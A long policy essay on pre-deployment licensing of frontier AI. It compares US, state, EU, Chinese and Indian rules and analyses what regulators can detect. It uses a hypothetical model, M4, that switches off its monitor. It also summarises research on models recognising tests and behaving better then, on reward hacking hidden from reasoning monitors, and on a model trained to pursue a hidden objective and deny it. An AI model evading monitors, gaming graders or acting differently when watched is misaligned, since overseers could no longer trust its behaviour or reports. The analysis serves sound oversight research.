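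A licensing requirement could survive a court ruling that models are speech. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale or ban of TikTok in January 2025, it assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the government's concern about foreign access to Americans' data strong enough to justify the law. Congress could still prepare for stricter First Amendment review by setting short deadlines, publishing the standards and giving refused applicants a fast route to a judge. The deadlines would constrain testing, because a week-long test takes a week however many computers the agency has, and an agency that finds something odd will want to run more tests.

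### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026, and none of them would clearly create a license.

| Bill | Main requirement | Permission needed for release? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Testing by the Energy Department and disclosure to it | No, but a developer that refuses to take part may not deploy | In committee |
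| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and outside assessment | No | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | A means of emergency shutdown | No | Blocked in the Senate in mid-September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner and Schatz) | Testing, government access before release and incident reports | Not as such, though the standards would be binding | Blocked in the Senate on September 29, 2026 |
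| Draft by Senate negotiators | A duty of care | No, but the government could block unsafe models | Talks stalled by late September 2026 |

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a developer license in their 2023 outline. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would instead have the Energy Department set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), emphasized that developers would have to submit information to the department before deployment.

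The bill is stronger than a disclosure law because Marlow could not legally deploy M4 without handing over what the department asked for. But the bill sets no score that M4 must reach. If the department's testers saw M4 disable its monitor, they could report it to Congress, but Marlow could still deploy the model. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

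Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting; H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with support from both parties. Coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, and one sponsor said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that this would spare start-ups. According to the forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident do not require any harm to have occurred. The Commerce Department would learn who owns each large developer, and congressional auditors would check every year whether the private assessors were still independent of the companies.

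The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets the developer decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. It also objects that the bill would override state laws on catastrophic AI risk immediately and permanently, while the private market for assessments would take years to build. In the meantime, Marlow could face less outside scrutiny than it does now under state law.

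John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored what the press called a "kill switch" bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act and reports that Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. An emergency shutdown is useful only after somebody notices that a running model is doing harm, so it complements a license but can't replace one. Before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect progress on his bill, Hawley's safety bill, or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

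Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the same shortcut on September 29. His office calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner and Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced it five days earlier, and Warner had said the attempt would probably fail (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

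This bill comes closer to pre-deployment approval than any other that senators have introduced. If the board made "leaves its monitor running" a binding standard, M4 would fail it, and releasing M4 would break the law. Marlow would still not need the board's permission, though. If the board had not finished testing after 45 days, Marlow could apparently release the model and risk breaking the law. An earlier bill that Warner introduced in July had the same gap. It would have given the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that release did not depend on completing the tests, and that the bill had no process for resolving disagreements over the results. The July text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defined a safety incident broadly, as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life,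 health, property or the environment. M4 could meet that definition by disabling its monitor, even if nothing else went wrong.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's request. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he wanted a role for "independent judges", Roll Call reported. Judges could add the kind of review that *Freedman* requires, but they could also slow every decision. Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

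Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By September 29, bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

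### State laws on disclosure and audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that go further than Congress has, but none of these laws requires developers to get approval before deploying a frontier model either. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

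California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, which would include Marlow. Marlow must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on M4 when it releases the model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. California officials could therefore learn that M4 was dangerous before any customer had used it, but the law gives them no power to block its release.

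Under California's SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident. The conditions and the 15-day reporting deadline are the same as in Anthropic's later federal proposal. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They see it as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

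New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Even under the ban, Marlow would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

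Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may come months after Marlow releases M4, and M4 may have a successor by then.

States can also ask a court to restrict a specific developer. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If a judge agreed, OpenAI alone would need a kind of license to develop new models, and the court would act as its regulator.

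### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through society. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. M4's training would take twenty times the threshold. Marlow would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that M4 would cross it, which could be before training starts. Marlow could argue that M4 poses no systemic risk, but it would have to follow the rules while the Commission considered the argument.

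Marlow must then evaluate M4, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed guidance. Companies that sign it must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control over the model. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report does not need the AI Office's approval. Marlow decides whether the risk is acceptable, but must explain its reasoning in writing to a regulator that can penalize it. Meta refused to sign the code, and companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

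These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring older models into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026. The EU's efforts to postpone parts of the Act mainly concern high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not these duties.

The Commission can demand documents from Marlow and evaluate M4, either directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require Marlow to reduce the risk. It can also tell Marlow to restrict M4's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these instructions requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever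 is higher.

The Commission's power is therefore closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to the FDA's power to refuse a drug. It is effective against a model that runs on Marlow's servers, but not against downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission also needs evidence of danger, which it may not have until M4 has been in use for some time.

The Act does not clearly cover models that developers use only internally. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble suggests that purely internal use may also fall outside the rules, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. If Marlow kept M4 as a private tool for building M5, it could argue that the Act did not apply, but the Commission could dispute this.

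### China

China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot.

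If Marlow wanted to offer M4 in China through a local company, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The company files a description of its algorithm with the CAC, including its purpose and an assessment of its risks.
2. It tests the training data and the model's answers against a government standard.
3. It sends the CAC's provincial office a security report, its user agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
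4. The provincial office reviews the file, tests the service and passes the case to the national CAC.
5. If the national regulator is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display to users.

An app that only connects to a model already on the register can usually go through a simpler local registration. The CAC had recorded 302 filings by the end of 2024 and about 750 by the end of 2025. Although the procedure is officially a filing rather than a license application, it works much like pre-deployment approval, because a company cannot lawfully open its service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone only in August 2023, after clearing the process.

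China's tests focus on the content a model produces. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and continuing through discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps much of this approach.

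None of these questions would show what M4 does when it works unattended for a week. The pass mark would not help much either, because the Chinese standard allows bad answers to 10% of the sampled questions, and M4 disabled its monitor in only 2% of its long projects. A censor can tolerate an occasional forbidden sentence, since officials can punish the company and have the sentence corrected, but a single project in which a model escapes monitoring could be disastrous.

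The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would not cover Marlow's internal use of M4, and they most likely would not cover a Chinese developer publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download.

In July 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models, with governments wanting a say in when the models are released, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. An agency in China already holds back services until it has seen their test results. For this review to help against misalignment, the agency would have to change the tests and extend the rules to models that are never released to the public.

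### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly tried the most direct approach. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. This followed a dispute over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory did not explain how to apply, what applicants had to prove about a model or how long a decision would take, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could bind anyone. After start-ups protested, a minister said it was meant for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

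## What a regulator can and cannot detect

India's advisory did not specify what a company had to prove about its model. An agency deciding on M4 would have to specify this, and it could only ask for proof that existing tests can provide. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments for each requirement as one of the five main obstacles to approval regulation, and includes better evaluation techniques among its most urgent recommendations.

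### What Marlow would submit

Marlow's application would probably contain several types of evidence. Capability tests measure what M4 can do when it tries, such as breaking into a network or copying itself to another computer. Behavior tests give M4 an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does, as Marlow's 200 long projects did. Researchers can also record the numbers M4 computes while it works and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception. A safety case combines these results into a single argument.

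Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows roughly how much reading this would involve. Its section on loss of control starts on page 63, after those on weapons, hacking and manipulation. That section includes an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions, and a separate list of the key assumptions behind the conclusions. A regulator short of time might do well to start with the assumptions.

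*Safety Cases* (2024) said that earlier proposals were vague about the required evidence, and set out four arguments a developer could make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability is the easiest to support, because capability tests are enough. Marlow can't use this argument for M4, which has already shown that it can switch off a monitor. Marlow would have to argue that a second monitor would catch M4, or that further training had made M4 trustworthy.

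Google DeepMind made an inability argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, claiming that the model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined that argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They brainstormed ways the conclusion could be wrong and developed the three most promising into full counterarguments. An agency could do the same with M4 by having its staff write the strongest case they can that the model is dangerous, then checking whether Marlow's evidence rebuts it. As models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to argue inability, and more will have to rely on behavior tests, which are harder to interpret.

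### Finding a fault and ruling one out

If M4 disables its monitor once in testing, the agency knows that M4 can do it and sometimes does. A test in which M4 leaves the monitor running is much weaker evidence that M4 won't disable it, because it might have done so in the next project.

Capability tests have the same problem, because they can show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one. If M4 fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped it too early. OpenAI makes this point about the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. A test measures the model and the harness together, so a customer with a better harness may get abilities out of M4 that the agency never saw.

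Clean results do still put a limit on how often a fault can occur. Suppose M4 disables its monitor in a share *p* of long projects. The chance that *n* independent projects all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n projects without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 projects without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The same rule of thumb applies to side effects in a drug trial.

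| Clean projects | Failure rate the tests leave room for | Failures at that rate in a million projects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If Marlow's customers run 500,000 long projects a year, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with M4 working unwatched in 500 of them. That may be tolerable if M4 does so only to finish faster. If one such project could end in disaster, the agency would want around three million tests, as in the last row of the table. At a week each, these would take about 57,000 years of running time. Marlow could run many of them at once, but at an assumed $1,000 each they would cost $3 billion, compared with $3 million for 3,000.

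Finding a common fault takes far fewer tests than finding a rare one. If M4 disables its monitor in 2% of long projects, a regulator that runs 150 such projects has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

The formula also assumes that the projects are independent. Test writers often produce thousands of cases from a few templates by changing details such as the customer's name and the programming language. If Marlow's 3,000 projects came from 30 templates, and M4 always behaved the same way within a template, Marlow would in effect have run 30 tests. The bound would then be about 10%, rather than the 0.1% an agency would calculate by counting projects.

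### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a more serious difficulty, because it undermines the bound even when Marlow has run plenty of varied projects.

Suppose M4 recognizes 90% of the test projects as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 are evidence of how it treats customers, so the bound is 3/300, or 1%, ten times what the agency would have calculated. If M4 recognizes every test, the 3,000 clean results put no limit on its behavior elsewhere, and 30,000 more tests of the same sort would not help.

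Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) describes an experiment that asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given a random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

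A model's ability to recognize tests matters to a regulator only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is evidence that it does. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, studied a training method intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. Across 26 tests, the method cut such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and the researchers found that such thoughts made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later work with OpenAI on how awareness of tests and oversight affects models. Another joint study found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader would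 reward over what the user asked for.

The same doubt applies to Kaplan's audits of four Claude models. An agency that ranked them by audit score would have called the largest the safest, but it could not have known from the scores alone whether that was right.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but at least two of the models, both versions of Claude, could distinguish such tests from real use when the testers asked them to.

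Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building the test from real projects. They can also study and alter the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to the idea that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This method gives a regulator a rough idea of how much a good score depends on the model recognizing the test. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and researchers may not find all the patterns that matter.

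### A training penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitoring software to read it. If M4 wrote that it was about to switch off a slow monitor, Marlow could step in. The written reasoning is some of the best evidence available about misalignment, but developers can accidentally spoil it.

In October 2026, Google described such a case involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. M4 would be reward hacking if it edited a program's tests instead of repairing the program as instructed. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. By the end of training, the model used words related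 to hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% rise, 126 at the end. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Its operators would have seen a modest drop in shortcuts, while the number they missed rose from 11 to 46. This example is simplified, because a sign of hacking is not quite the same as a hack. Still, a regulator that received only the monitor's counts would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

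AISI researchers saw something similar with a different penalty, one meant to keep a model from changing too much during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were honestly solving the problem. The researchers used open models, so others can check the result.

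Google detected its case because its researchers could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions at several points in training, and could compare that training run with another. An agency that received only the finished model could not have made these comparisons. It would need the training records, including what the developer rewarded and penalized, and permission to ask the engineers why they made those choices.

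### How much access an auditor needs

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how access affects what auditors find. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks in the systems that grade AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of those quirks. The model also exploited others that had only been described in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the graders, whatever users wanted. It avoided admitting this when asked.

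Four teams who knew nothing about how the model was trained had three days to investigate it for concerning behavior and explain the cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways and examined its internals. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

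Only one team had restricted access, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from access and how much from luck or skill. It also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the quirks the model exploited. Real misalignment might leave no such evidence in the data, and a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find. The result is best read as a warning about the weakest form of access, since an agency that could only question M4 from outside might well miss a flaw that three days with the files would reveal.

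### Where a regulator could see more than the developer

By late 2026, outside evaluators had begun working inside AI companies, under agreements that show what a company offers when the law doesn't require it. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced many of the terms.

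Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to check four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that they have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's staff will see relevant training data, unreleased models and versions saved during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

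The evaluator Transluce published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from past training and tests, selected internal evaluations and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce can report what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about the internal model. A committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation will receive the unredacted findings.

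In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers told NPR that the program fell well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

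An approval agency would have more leverage than any of these evaluators because it could refuse to decide until it had what it asked for. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. That list doesn't include training data, which every successful team in the auditing experiment had. A licensing law could require it, along with internal messages and interviews that the company has not arranged.

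Compulsory access would also help a regulator verify outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of December 4 to provide the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The company's concern is reasonable. An agency could address it by reading the material in confidence, as the FDA does with trade secrets, but the public would then have to trust the agency.

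A regulator also has the advantage of seeing several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. If a competitor's model hid its mistakes on long projects, Marlow might never hear of it. An agency that reviewed both companies could test M4 for the same behavior the next week.

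Comparing developers can also expose a doubtful measurement that a reviewer who saw only one company's models would miss. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, judged by Anthropic's version of a capability index. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

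A government agency may also know things that no company is allowed to know. Since 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has helped Anthropic test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information, and the two have built a filter for conversations about such information. Government testers also have classified tests of models' hacking ability. This classified knowledge helps mostly with assessing misuse. Officials have no such knowledge about why models deceive their operators, so they would start from roughly where the companies are on misalignment.

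A reviewer with nothing to gain from a launch may read the same file differently. OpenAI says it brings in outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation". In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR didn't need new experiments to raise either point, but it did need to be free to say that the argument was weak.

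### Where a regulator would see less

Marlow's engineers watched M4 fail for months, and much of what they know is not in any document. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives its aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand, which implies that such a gap exists. Von Arx said that outsiders find their blind spots by interviewing employees. Even then, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An agency could require sworn answers, but it would first have to know what to ask.

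A regulator would struggle to find staff, though perhaps less than people fear. METR's study of one question at Anthropic involved about fifteen interviews and took some 27 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. If an agency did similar work on the four risks in Anthropic's framework, at ten companies, twice a year, it would need to complete 80 studies. These would take about 2,200 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 48 people. The FDA employs thousands of reviewers. The main difficulty would be hiring 48 people with the right skills when AI companies want them too. A full review of a reluctant company would also be harder than a narrow study with a cooperative one.

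Computation is a bigger constraint for behavior tests. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study. An agency that depended on Marlow in the same way would have to test M4 on Marlow's computers, where Marlow could see what the agency was testing. If the agency paid for its own computation, 3,000 week-long projects at the assumed $1,000 each would cost $3 million, or 3% of the $100 million a year that a draft House bill implies for CAISI, the US government's testing center. The agency could afford that for one model but not for every version of every model, so it would mostly have to check samples of the developers' own tests.

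Time is the hardest resource for a regulator to get. A good investigator looks at one result before designing the next test. If each project lasts a week, Transluce can complete at most six in sequence in its six weeks, however many computers it has. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed. That delay does little harm to a published review, but under an approval rule, either M4's release would be held up the whole time or Marlow would press the agency to decide with less evidence.

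Even with more access and more time, a regulator might not get a clear answer. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. An agency could read every file Marlow has on M4 and still share the company's uncertainty about what the files show.

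## Which routes to a dangerous deployment a license closes

An agency that is still unsure about M4 after reading every file must still approve or refuse it. Without an agency, Marlow's chief executive faces the same choice. Simple arithmetic shows when giving the decision to an agency changes the outcome.

### The approval threshold

Suppose a release brings the decision maker a benefit *B* if the model is safe and a loss *L* if it is dangerous, and let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. On average, a release is worthwhile if:

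(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of danger at which the decision maker still allows deployment. When the loss is much larger than the benefit, the threshold is roughly *B* divided by *L*. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses an equivalent cutoff to study drug approval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) bases the amount of evidence an AI test must supply on a similar comparison of losses and on how likely danger seemed before the test.

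Suppose Marlow would earn $3 billion from a safe M4, and a disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $17 billion. Its threshold is then 3/20, or 15%. Society would gain $10 billion from a safe M4 but lose $190 billion in a disaster, so an agency acting for society would have a threshold of 10/200, or 5%. If M4 has a 10% chance of being dangerous, Marlow would release it and the agency would refuse it. If a court could make Marlow pay the full $190 billion, its threshold would fall to 3/193, or 1.6%, but Marlow doesn't have that much.

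Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar gap in an economic model of AI development. The developer in their model is harmed by an algorithm's side effects like everyone else, but considers only its own harm. It therefore releases some algorithms that a planner who counted all the harm would hold back.

Decision makers rarely state a risk threshold as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which safeguards are adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". The developer's own governance body judges whether they do. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has settled on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent acceptance criteria across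 developers as an unsolved problem. A licensing law that said only "acceptable risk" would leave the agency to choose the threshold.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 of 10,000 frontier models (2%) are dangerous. A test flags 60% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability that such a model is dangerous |
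|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 980 | 10.9% |
| Clean | 80 | 8,820 | 0.9% |

Most flagged models are safe because safe models are far more common. Developers with a 15% threshold therefore release every model, flagged or not, and 2% of all models are dangerous and get released.

A regulator with a 5% threshold refuses the flagged models and approves those that pass the test. This blocks 10% of the safe models and leaves 80 dangerous releases, or 0.8% of all models. It also prevents dangerous releases amounting to another 1.2% of all models. Those releases were knowingly accepted risk, because the developers had seen the flags and would have gone ahead. The 80 that remain are cases of undetected misalignment. Those models passed the test, so the regulator had no more reason to stop them than the developers did.

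A regulator with a 15% threshold would change nothing, since it would approve every model the developers wanted to release. Lobbying or political pressure could push a strict regulator's threshold up to that level.

Between 0.9% and 10.9%, the exact threshold makes no difference. Regulators with thresholds of 1% and 10% would both refuse the flagged models and approve the rest. Below 0.9%, the regulator refuses every model, because even a clean result leaves too much doubt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates how a strict limit might work for hacking risk. Under its provisional estimates for June 2026, the most advanced models were too risky for public access even with ordinary strong safeguards, and only internal use was clearly acceptable. The paper's dollar figures are placeholders, so these estimates do not show that those models should have stayed private.

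How much a license can do also depends on the quality of the test. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, a flagged model would have a 3.9% chance of being dangerous, and even the 5% regulator would approve it. If the test caught 90%, that chance would be 15.5%, and the developers would hold the model back themselves. In this example, the power to refuse matters most when the evidence is strong enough for the regulator to refuse the model but too weak for the developers to hold it back. M4's 4 failures in 200 projects could easily be that kind of evidence.

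### What a second test adds

Suppose the regulator requires a second test of the same quality and refuses any model that either test flags. If the tests err independently, a dangerous model has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of passing both. Dangerous releases fall to 0.32% of all models. Safe models pass both tests 81% of the time, so the regulator blocks 19% of them.

A second test also affects developers who don't need permission to release a model. A model that both tests flag has a 42% chance of being dangerous, so a developer who accepts at most a 15% risk would not release it. Requiring the second test would therefore reduce dangerous releases from 2% to 1.28%, even if the regulator could not block a release.

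If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it achieves nothing.

| Who decides, and on what evidence | Dangerous releases, as a share of all models | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at 15%, one test | 2% | 0% |
| Developer at 15%, two independent tests | 1.28% | 1% |
| Regulator at 15%, one test | 2% | 0% |
| Regulator at 5%, one test | 0.8% | 10% |
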